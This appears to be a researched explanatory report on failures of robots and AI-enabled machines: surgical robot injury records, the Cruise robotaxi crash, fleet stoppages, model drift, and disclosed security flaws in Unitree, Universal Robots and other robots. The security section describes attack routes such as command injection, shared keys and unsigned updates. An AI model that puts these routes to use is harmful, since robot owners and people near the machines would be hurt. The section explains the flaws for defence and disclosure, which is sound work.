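Arcing, in which electricity jumps from an instrument to nearby tissue, led to an injury, typically a burn, in about one report in six. System errors rarely injured anyone directly but forced a conversion in 62 per cent of cases. While a factory robot can stay idle until a technician arrives, a patient in the middle of an operation cannot wait long. The team has to restart the robot, switch to another technique or postpone the rest of the procedure, all of which take time.

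Only nine of the 144 deaths appear in reports that also describe a malfunction. Alemzadeh and colleagues read a sample of the injury and death reports for the years up to 2012. The reports attributed about a third of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7 per cent to mistakes by the surgical team, and most contained little or no information about the cause. Malfunctions were involved in a larger share of the injuries, about 62 per cent. These figures describe machines in use more than a decade ago and do not cover the additional ways AI-enabled medical devices can fail.

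### Why these records do not give a failure rate

Failure rates are hard to calculate because records of both failures and robot use are poor. Even counts of robot-related deaths differ. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. The two counts presumably used different definitions or searches. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that robot injuries have no standard classification code, so researchers have to search for keywords. Those searches miss accidents whose descriptions don't mention a robot and include irrelevant ones. For example, a search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns a report of a worker crushed by a robot arm in 2024, but also a report of a worker who died of natural causes.

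Injury reports can increase because reporting changes, even when the injury rate does not. The FDA received 938 of the 1,391 surgical injury reports in 2013. Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted the events by the date they happened and found that the rate of injuries and deaths per operation had been roughly constant since 2007, so many of the 2013 reports must have concerned earlier operations. The FDA and the media had raised concerns about robotic surgery that year, and the manufacturer had changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012.

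Records usually omit how much robots are used. If claims in Ohio halved while the number of robots doubled, claims per robot fell by three quarters, but if people also spent half as many hours near robots, the risk per hour did not change. Nobody recorded those hours, so the claims cannot show how much the risk fell, if at all. They also cannot show whether a stop function meets its Performance Level.

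For surgical robots, dividing the reported injuries and deaths by the manufacturer's published number of operations gives a rate of about 83 per 100,000. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds because many events go unreported. Even a complete count would combine the risk from the robot with the risk from the operation itself. Reported deaths were nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in the more common robotic procedures, but surgery in those areas is more complex even without a robot. Separating the two risks would require comparing similar patients who had the same operation with and without a robot.

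### Malfunction or tampering?

*From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an article by the security company IOActive, argues that a deliberate attack could have the same outcome, though it misdates the Ajin accident to 2015. The databases would not necessarily reveal an attack, because if nobody suspected tampering, the person filing the report would call it a malfunction. Of the 1,078 reports of surgical instruments operating unintentionally, 400 also mention something broken, which would explain many of those cases. The other 678 mention nothing broken, but that is not evidence of attacks.

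If a robot starts while a technician is inside the cell and its controller has stored only a few error codes, investigators should copy the controller's memory before anyone restarts the machine, since a restart may erase evidence. They can then compare the program, speed limits and safety settings with a trusted copy kept elsewhere. A difference does not prove an attack, because technicians change settings for ordinary reasons and don't always record it. To find out who made the change, investigators need records kept outside the robot, such as work orders, door logs and network connection logs. They also have to correct for differences between the systems' clocks, or they may put the events in the wrong order.

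Engineers can also examine the parts and try to reproduce the fault on an identical machine. A broken cable or a welded-shut relay contact may explain the robot's movement without an attacker, but it doesn't rule one out, because an intruder could have disabled the stop function that should have caught the fault. Logs that show no intrusion are also weak evidence against an attack if an intruder could have edited them. If the controller recorded almost nothing and the other records are missing, investigators may have to conclude that the cause is unknown.

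Camera footage at Ajin showed who had entered the cell and that nobody had locked it out, but it could not show why the arm moved. Witnesses were less reliable, and one worker contradicted his own signed statement at the trial. A proper lockout would have protected Elsea whether the start signal came from a clean sensor, a colleague at the control panel or an intruder on the network.

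## What new malfunctions do learned components bring?

In the accidents at Ajin and in Goseong, a sensor probably detected a part or a box, and the arm made the next movement in its program. Engineers can trace such failures to a missing guard or a skipped lockout. A learned component can fail even when nothing is broken and the program runs as written, because its behaviour depends on the examples in its training data. If the plant changes after training, the component's output can become less accurate, and the people who should notice may have stopped checking. Companies also install the same software in hundreds of machines, which all share its weaknesses.

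### Unfamiliar conditions and confident errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. Suppose the warehouse robot's developers test its person detector on 10,000 images of people, ten of which show someone crouching. A network that misses every crouching person can still find 99.9 per cent of the people in the test. That figure is accurate for the test images, but in a warehouse where staff restock the bottom shelves all day, a fifth of the people in view might be crouching, and the same network would miss at least one person in five.

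Waymo's expansion exposes its cars to this problem on public roads. The company is deploying them in 15 US cities so far, and they keep running into events that nobody prepared them for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Not every glitch is a case of distribution shift, since a hand-written rule or an outdated map can also make a car stop. To find out whether one is, engineers would have to run the recorded camera and laser data through the network again and check whether it misread the scene.

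A network may also give no sign that a scene is unfamiliar. Many classification networks compute a raw number x for each category, then convert it into a score by dividing eˣ by the sum of eˣ over all categories, so that the scores add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a crouching worker in a brown coat produces 6 for "crate", 1 for "person" and 0 for "shelf". The score for "crate" is then 403.4 / (403.4 + 2.7 + 1), or about 99 per cent. The score only compares "crate" with the other two labels, so it can be high even for something unlike anything in the training data. Planning software that treats the score as a probability will let the robot drive on. An attacker can cause the same kind of error with a specially made input.

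Predictions of movement can be wrong in a similar way. In April 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled the software in 300 cars because it could mispredict how articulated vehicles such as buses and tractor-trailers would move, according to the recall notice *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023). These vehicles bend in the middle, so the rear does not move like the back of a rigid car. The notice does not give the software's confidence scores for the wrong predictions.

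### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crossing on the far side, where a woman had started to cross against her signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

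Cruise (2024) submitted its law firm's report to the state's utilities regulator, with a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent attached. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in these documents. The table follows that reconstruction, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
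| −7.7 | Its software predicts that she will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. The car is moving at about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
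| −0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

The car accelerated towards the woman because a learned component predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone on a crossing, and the extra speed left less time to react to a surprise. The software had also calculated paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide, or treat the Nissan's impact as a reason to brake.

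It is less clear whether a human driver would have avoided hitting her. Research cited by Exponent found that drivers take about two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the woman was in the Cruise car's lane for only 0.78 seconds before the impact. A person who reacted only when she entered the lane would have hit her too. But the Nissan struck her in plain view more than two seconds earlier, and Koopman notes that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Exponent calculated that the car's computer could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered the lane.

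The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit and on which side, then chose a response. It sorted objects into two groups, one for vehicles and other large objects, the other for people and other small objects. Anything it could not identify went into the group with people, so it did not have to recognise the woman to treat the impact as a possible injury. But she was so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid much of her from the laser scanners, and the software wrongly registered a side impact.

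Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) confirms that this error made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The car's failure to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb also contributed, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote staff in Arizona had connected to it. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

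Her body resisted the car's movement so strongly that a front wheel spun. The car's fault-monitoring software registered the slipping wheel as an apparent problem with the car's ability to drive and brought it gradually to a stop. The car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Its software still had not recognised that someone was underneath.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure and did not assign a single root cause. The crash was not purely a failure of machine learning, because although a learned prediction contributed to the car's speed, the decision to pull over followed from a rule that engineers had chosen for side impacts. The public description of the collision detector mentions thresholds but does not establish whether any part of it was learned. Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigation reports present the most favourable picture possible,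 because Cruise commissioned them while trying to regain regulators' trust, and parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out.

The flaw was in all 950 copies of the software that Cruise recalled. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles, too few to expect even one such collision. If each of the 950 cars had driven 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have had one roughly every two and a half months to two years. Cruise wrote a software update and reported that a car with it would have remained stationary on 2 October.

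Koopman proposes that a car wait for remote staff before it moves after a collision. He suspects that Cruise's designers made their cars move quickly because earlier robotaxis had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. Waiting avoids the danger of moving too soon, but it can create another danger if many cars in a fleet wait at the same time.

### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco (Hoodline, 2025). Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these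 requests and delayed the responses (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If 20 employees each need half a minute per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, with ten requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. During a power cut, the same cautious rule might produce 60 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an employee. Asking for help delays a single car by a few seconds and may prevent a crash, but when many cars ask at once, they can block junctions that other cars and fire engines need.

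Waymo's explanation therefore points to a shortage of remote support, not a failure to recognise dark traffic lights. The company's statements, as reported by news outlets, do not give the number of requests or how long the cars waited. Lost mobile connections may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Adding staff would not help a car without a connection.

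During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo later began a software update to give every car more information about regional power cuts. The update could prevent a similar jam, but an earthquake could cut power, damage roads and increase emergency traffic all at once. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

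A larger stoppage followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out. Others stayed inside because traffic was passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some people were trapped for up to two hours.

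The police reported no injuries. Caixin Global (2026) mentioned minor collisions, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) described videos of other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis. Stopping is a reasonable safe state for a robot arm in a fenced cell, but on a fast road it exposes passengers to rear-end crashes. Each passenger also waits longer for help when more cars stop at once.

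This was a common-cause failure, since so many cars would not have stopped together by chance. The police called it only a "system malfunction" and gave no details. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), attributes it to a loss of contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop in every car. That explanation is plausible and fits Caixin Global's report that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, but it is not an official finding. No published evidence shows that a learned component misread anything.

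The consequences spread beyond Wuhan. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and had resumed by late July. On 9 July, Baidu's service in Wuhan was still suspended, and most of its cars there were parked under covers.

Learned models were less directly involved in the two stoppages than in the Cruise crash, where the car acted on a learned prediction. In San Francisco and Wuhan, the known or suspected weak points were services shared by the whole fleet. Still, cars that drive with learned components often need such services, because developers cannot foresee every scene and so give the car a way to request help. A defect in a shared model could stop or misdirect a fleet just as suddenly, for example if an update made every car misread the same kind of road sign.

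### Drift and false alarms in industrial plants

A model can also become less accurate after working well for years. Suppose a plant trains a model to recognise wear in a pump that runs at 1,500 revolutions per minute, where a rotor imbalance causes vibration at 25 cycles per second. If managers raise the speed to 1,800 revolutions per minute to increase output, the same imbalance causes vibration at 30 cycles per second. The model may then report a fault in a healthy pump, or miss a real one because it was trained on the old frequency. Engineers call this drift, a form of distribution shift that develops after installation, often because somebody changed the process without considering the model.

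The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners lists drift among the main risks of using AI in operational technology. It warns that new kinds of data and changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, which can reduce safety and availability. The guidance supports this mechanism but reports no measured case, so it does not show how quickly a typical model deteriorates. Plant operators have to measure this themselves by comparing the model's predictions with what technicians find when they open the machine.

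The harm a wrong output can do depends on where the model sits in the plant's control hierarchy. At level 1, next to the machinery, some modern controllers run small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a process in a known safe state. At levels 2 and 3, models search plant data for early signs of trouble, predict when equipment needs maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Language models are mostly used at the business levels above. A person usually reviews a wrong maintenance forecast at level 3 before anything happens, while an error at level 1 may affect the process immediately. The agencies advise particular caution with AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

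Human review works poorly if most warnings are false. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps, one of which is about to fail. It detects 95 per cent of failing pumps and wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy ones. It will flag about 20 healthy pumps and probably the failing one, so about 95 per cent of its alarms will be false. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. They also warn that false alarms distract operators, can shut down a plant unnecessarily and may lead to further human error.

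The guidance includes a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the assessment lists is that the company may replace equipment too early, which is mainly a financial loss. A missed failure could be more dangerous, especially if technicians have stopped their regular inspections because they expect the model to warn them.

Poor explainability makes both kinds of error harder to correct. If a conventional alarm goes off because pressure has passed a fixed limit, an operator can check the gauge. A neural network may combine hundreds of measurements into one warning, and nobody can easily tell which of them mattered or whether one came from a broken sensor. Developers have tools for estimating this, but the agencies consider it an open question whether the tools are adequate for operational technology. An operator may have to either ignore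 an unexplained warning or order a costly shutdown.

### When people stop checking

Operators may also trust a model too much. If it has been right for months, they have good reason to spend their attention elsewhere, and they may then miss a danger that the model misses. They also get less practice. An operator who used to correct a process by hand every week might do so only twice a year once a model handles the rest. Those two corrections are likely to be the most difficult, and the operator will have to make them after months without practice.

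CISA and its partners warn of both effects and recommend that staff keep practising manual operation. They also suggest checking a model's output against independent evidence, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings or the operator's own senses. The guidance contains no measurements of how much skill operators lose, so its warning about skill loss is based on expert judgement. The IIHS warning about partial automation is consistent with this, but it concerns drivers, whose work differs from that of control-room operators.

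This is a problem for the guidance, because one of its main protections is to keep a human involved in critical decisions, a point NSA (2025) repeats in its summary. An operator who has lost the skill to run the process by hand is less able to judge whether the model's advice is wrong. A plant that relies on human review therefore has to pay for operators to practice manual control, even though this looks unproductive as long as the model works.

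Surgeons can face the same problem with much less time to check. A surgical navigation system shows the position of an instrument on a scan of the patient, which helps when the surgeon cannot see its tip. If a learned component misaligns the scan and the patient by a few millimetres, the display may still look normal. The surgeon can compare the display with visible anatomy, but the system is most useful where little anatomy is visible.

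Injury reports about such a device do not show that its AI caused the injuries. As with surgical robots, a rise in reports may only reflect more operations or more publicity. Even an accurate report may establish only that a surgeon was using the device when the patient was hurt. To show that the AI was the cause, investigators would need the software version, the instrument position shown on the display, and independent evidence of the instrument's actual position. They could then run the same scan through the earlier version and see whether the error disappeared.

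A recall is stronger evidence of a defect, but it does not prove that the defect injured anyone or that it was in the learned component rather than in ordinary code or a cable. Cruise's recall is unusually informative because the company named the faulty function and linked it to a particular injury.

The nine agencies write that language models in industrial plants "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary and does not prohibit other uses, such as business tasks or advice to operators.

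It is harder to say what counts as making a safety decision. Suppose a language model summarises 300 alarms for an operator and leaves out one about a gas leak. If the operator then keeps the plant running, a person has formally made the decision, but without seeing the gas leak alarm. The agencies warn that false information can lead to unsafe operating conditions. A plant can reduce this danger by displaying safety alarms separately and never letting the model filter them.

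## What security weaknesses have been found in robots already in use?

Nobody has shown that an attacker caused any of the failures described so far, but robots also have vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. Publicly listed vulnerabilities have a CVE number, and many also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Most of the flaws below are in ordinary software, such as the program that connects a robot to Wi-Fi, and have little to do with machine learning. The evidence comes mainly from security researchers who broke into test machines, so it shows what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has tried.

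### Missing logins and shared keys

A robot without authentication does not check who sends it commands, so anyone who can reach it over a network or by radio can do much of what its operator can. Designers sometimes leave out the check for messages between a robot's own programs because they assume outsiders cannot send any. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an entry in a European catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes this mistake in mobile robots from the Danish company MiR. The robots exposed their internal messages on every network connection, including poorly secured wireless ones.

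Six years later, GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) described a similar flaw in the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker on the same network could store a program on the robot and link it to a button on the controller. The link would survive a restart. When the owner pressed the button, perhaps days after the attacker had left, the program would run with full control of the robot's computer.

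The Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, has three flaws involving missing or weak checks. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises the advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. CVE-2026-12989 lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. CVE-2026-12990 lets a modified copy of the control app join a live session without the operator noticing. CVE-2026-12991 lets an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control or stopping the robot through the app. The flaws affect version 5.5.0 of the controller app made by Ghost Robotics, the robot's manufacturer, and INCIBE knew of no fix.

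Other robots require a password or key, but every machine of the same model uses the same one. An attacker can buy one robot, extract the key from its software and use it against all the others. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) lists a built-in password of this kind for the control dashboard of MiR's robots. This resembles a common-cause failure, since one leaked key removes this protection from a whole fleet.

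### Input that the robot runs as a command

Programs often pass text they receive, such as the name of a Wi-Fi network, to the operating system. If a program does not filter this text, an attacker can hide a system command in it that the robot will run. This is called command injection. On many robots the command runs with root privileges, which give the attacker full control of the computer.

In 2026 Universal Robots fixed a command injection flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs its collaborative robot arms, which often work beside people without a fence. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, the flaw, CVE-2026-8153, has a CVSS severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and affects every version before 5.25.1. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty discovered it and coordinated the disclosure through CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

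The attacker needs no password, but the attack works only if the robot's owner has switched on a service called the Dashboard Server and the attacker can reach it over the network. Universal Robots does not design its products to be directly accessible from the internet, and company firewalls normally block such connections. An infected computer on the factory network could still reach the robot unless the company has separated the two.

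The new version protects only robots that have it installed. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it became public, although TechRadar's headline was about malware targeting industrial robots.

### Unsigned updates and cloud permissions

A digital signature lets a robot check that a software update comes from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk) lacked this protection.

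The exoskeleton checks an update only with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of the file. A checksum detects accidental damage during a download, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new checksum to match. Someone who can install false updates can replace the robot's software, and the replacement may well survive a restart. The researchers sent the window cleaner only harmless test data, so they did not demonstrate a complete takeover with a false update.

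Many owners control their robots through the manufacturer's cloud, which should give each account access only to its own machines. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark's robot vacuums identified themselves to the cloud with digital certificates that carried far too many permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

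In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one cloud region, and about 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply linked to the command feature. He did not take over those vacuums, so the number indicates how many might have been vulnerable, not how many people were affected.

In February 2026, engineer Sammy Azdoufal gained access to floor plans, camera feeds and control of 6,700 vacuums around the world while building his own remote control for a DJI Romo vacuum. Weak access controls on DJI's servers let him in, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*.

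Flaws in a cloud service can expose large numbers of robots, but the manufacturer can fix them for everyone at once. SharkNinja corrected its permissions in July 2026 without asking owners to install anything. Universal Robots' customers, however, have to update their robots themselves, and some may delay to avoid interrupting production.

### Unitree's robots, 2025 to 2026

Unitree's robots have had several of these flaws. The security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on the company mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The number of known flaws therefore does not show that Unitree's products are less secure than its competitors'.

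In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on the Go1, a robot dog, without telling users. Anyone who came across its public web interface could see where the robots were and watch live pictures from those that were online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. An attacker could also take full control of a robot if its owner had not changed the default password. The two researchers confirmed the flaw, CVE-2025-2894, on each other's robots.

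Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the third-party service. It said that it had shut the service down and that newer models were unaffected. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the flaw an intentional breach of national security. Makris and Finisterre could not tell whether Unitree had introduced it deliberately or through careless programming.

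In September 2025 they published a flaw that did affect newer models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners use Bluetooth to send these robots their Wi-Fi settings. The robots accepted only encrypted settings, but every unit used the same key. The setup program also did not filter the settings before passing them to the operating system. Someone within Bluetooth range could combine the two weaknesses to gain full control of a robot.

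Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot, but they warned that an infected robot could look for others within range and infect them without human help. CISA rates the flaw as not automatable in an assessment included in its catalogue entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), which is hard to reconcile with the warning. Makris also worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, which had begun testing a Go2. He said he had tried to tell the force about the flaw before publishing it but got no answer.

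The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. GCVE lists the firmware (built-in software) of the Go2 up to version 1.1.8 and of the G1 up to version 1.4.4 as affected. Later versions may therefore contain the fix, but the entry does not confirm this.

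Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, also recorded ten minutes of traffic from a G1 and found that the robot sent a status report to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the temperature and torque of every joint, and the programs it was running. Its microphones and cameras supplied data to its internal network, but the researchers could not confirm that any sound or pictures left the robot. They call the G1 a covert surveillance node, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

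They also report a data rate of about one megabit per second on one connection, but sending 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes needs an average of only about 120 bits per second. Either the robot sent far more data than these reports, or the higher figure is not its average rate. A comparison table also lists the G1 as having no built-in secret keys, which conflicts with the text's description of keys that every unit shares.

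The flaws disclosed in August 2026 are different and affect the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two ways Olivier Laflamme found to gain full control of the computer that handles the robot's movement. One flaw, CVE-2026-76639, lets an attacker with access to the robot's network exploit a program that does not properly restrict which files a request can reach.

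An attacker exploiting CVE-2026-76640 had to start within Bluetooth range of the Unitree robot. The robot accepted the first setup message without pairing, but later steps required a secret key specific to that robot. Unitree's cloud service gave this key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could exploit a memory error in the Wi-Fi setup program and take full control of the robot.

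Laflamme also tested whether one robot could pass the attack on to another, using only two G1s in one room. The test makes the 2025 warning about spreading infections more credible, but it does not show how far an infection would travel in practice, since other robots may be out of range, switched off or running different firmware.

The evidence for Unitree's cloud fix is better than for its firmware fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News reported that Unitree had added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July. This stopped Laflamme's demonstration, but anyone who had already obtained a robot's key could still use it. The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version fixed either flaw. Laflamme said that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he had not checked this himself. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. called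 the problem largely fixed. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree models.

### An AI agent tests three consumer robots

Finding such flaws used to require specialists who knew robot software well. In a study published in March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how much of the work an AI agent could do. They gave their agent, CAI, access to three consumer robots and told it only the product names. A person guided each test and intervened for safety when the agent reached a manufacturer's cloud servers. Working together, the agent and its human guides found 38 vulnerabilities. The researchers rated 16 of them critical and 14 high.

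| Product | Flaws | Main physical concern | What the researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | An attacker could command a whole fleet | They could send commands to any connected mower |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 12 | An attacker could operate the motors while someone wears it | It accepts Bluetooth connections without a login; a suspected error that could reverse a motor setting remains unconfirmed |
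| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | An attacker could switch off the suction that holds it to the glass | It carries out motor commands without a login |

The Hookii lawnmower had several of the flaws described above. A maintenance service that required no login gave full control of the machine, and the mower's software contained a password shared by every Hookii mower. Hookii's message server, to which 267 mowers were connected, still had its default administrator password. An attacker who bought one mower could therefore reach all 267.

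The physical risks are less certain than some descriptions suggest. In the study, the 70-metre range comes from the data sheet of the window cleaner's Bluetooth module and does not apply to the exoskeleton. However, one of the study's co-authors writes in an IOActive article that attackers can run the exoskeleton's motor commands from up to 70 metres away.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim that finding these flaws would previously have taken months of specialist research, but their own estimates show a smaller gain. The tests with the agent took about seven hours in total, nearly five times as fast as the 33 hours they estimate human experts would need. A separate human team tested the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. The researchers acknowledge that the times are approximate and do not come from a controlled comparison.

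The researchers also have a commercial interest. Several work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent and sells robot security, and another works for IOActive, which sells security assessments. The paper recommends that manufacturers use AI to test and defend their robots. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the broader claim that AI has broken robot security, though it doesn't make the flaws less real.

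Many of the flaws were basic, such as missing logins and default passwords. The study therefore shows that an agent can quickly find simple mistakes, but not how well one would do against a carefully secured robot. Azdoufal's experience with the DJI vacuums offers some independent support, because he also used AI and found the problem without looking for it. If more people can find such flaws, manufacturers can rely less on obscurity to protect their software.

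### What vulnerability databases count

In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. The security company VicOne helped build it. The table shows results from its first analysis, as reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., with data up to 16 November.

| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
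|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,134 assessed | Attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| 255 specific to robots | Attack over a network needs no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 specific to robots | Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| 255 specific to robots | Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

Only eight records describe flaws that require touching the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require other access, such as an account on the machine. The safety figure is the group's judgement and does not count actual attacks or injuries.

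The publicly disclosed weaknesses in the database are not a random sample of all weaknesses. Researchers test robots they can afford and publish what seems interesting, so a popular robot dog may have many entries while an expensive industrial machine has none. The shares therefore describe known flaws, and they don't show that two thirds of robots are open to attack without a login.

A missing record of a fix can mean that the manufacturer did nothing, or that it fixed the flaw without saying so. For AI software, 90 per cent of the records had confirmed evidence of a fix, far more than for robots. Robot manufacturers may be slower to fix flaws, or they may document their fixes less well, and the numbers don't show which.

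Some flaws never receive a CVE number, so a database that relied on those numbers would miss them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request any for their 38 findings because they think the CVE system currently does little to get robots fixed. They also cite a 2024 backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database, which left 93.4 per cent of newly submitted entries unanalysed for months. AI could make such backlogs worse by finding flaws faster.

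### Why a severity score can misstate physical danger

CVSS version 3.1 scores how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its basic score has no separate term for injury. The 2025 Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots shows how the calculation works. GCVE rates the loss of confidentiality and integrity as high and the loss of availability as none. The formula assigns 0.56 to a high loss and 0 to no loss, then subtracts each value from 1 and multiplies the results:

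Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1) = 5.18

The ease of attack adds another 2.07, for a total of 7.25, which CVSS rounds up to 7.3. But Makris and Finisterre had demonstrated the flaw by restarting a robot, which makes it unavailable at least briefly. If the scorer had rated the loss of availability as high, the impact would have been 5.87 and the score 8.0. Neither score depends on where the robot is or who is near it.

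A flaw with a higher score can also be less physically dangerous. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave 9.8 to a Hookii database that anyone could reach from the internet, which mainly puts data at risk. They gave 9.1 to the window cleaner's missing Bluetooth login, which might let someone make a machine fall off a building.

A high score can also make a flaw seem more dangerous than it is. The Universal Robots flaw scored 9.8 because it gives an attacker full control of the robot's main computer, but whether the attacker could injure someone also depends on the separate safety functions and how close people are to the arm.

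IOActive helped develop the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) in 2018 to fill this gap, and Alias Robotics also promotes it. It adds the effect on safety, the robot's surroundings and the consequences for other physical systems. In principle, the same flaw could score higher on a robot that works among people than on one behind a fence. But scoring a flaw this way requires knowing how each owner uses the robot, which a manufacturer publishing one score for thousands of customers usually does not know.

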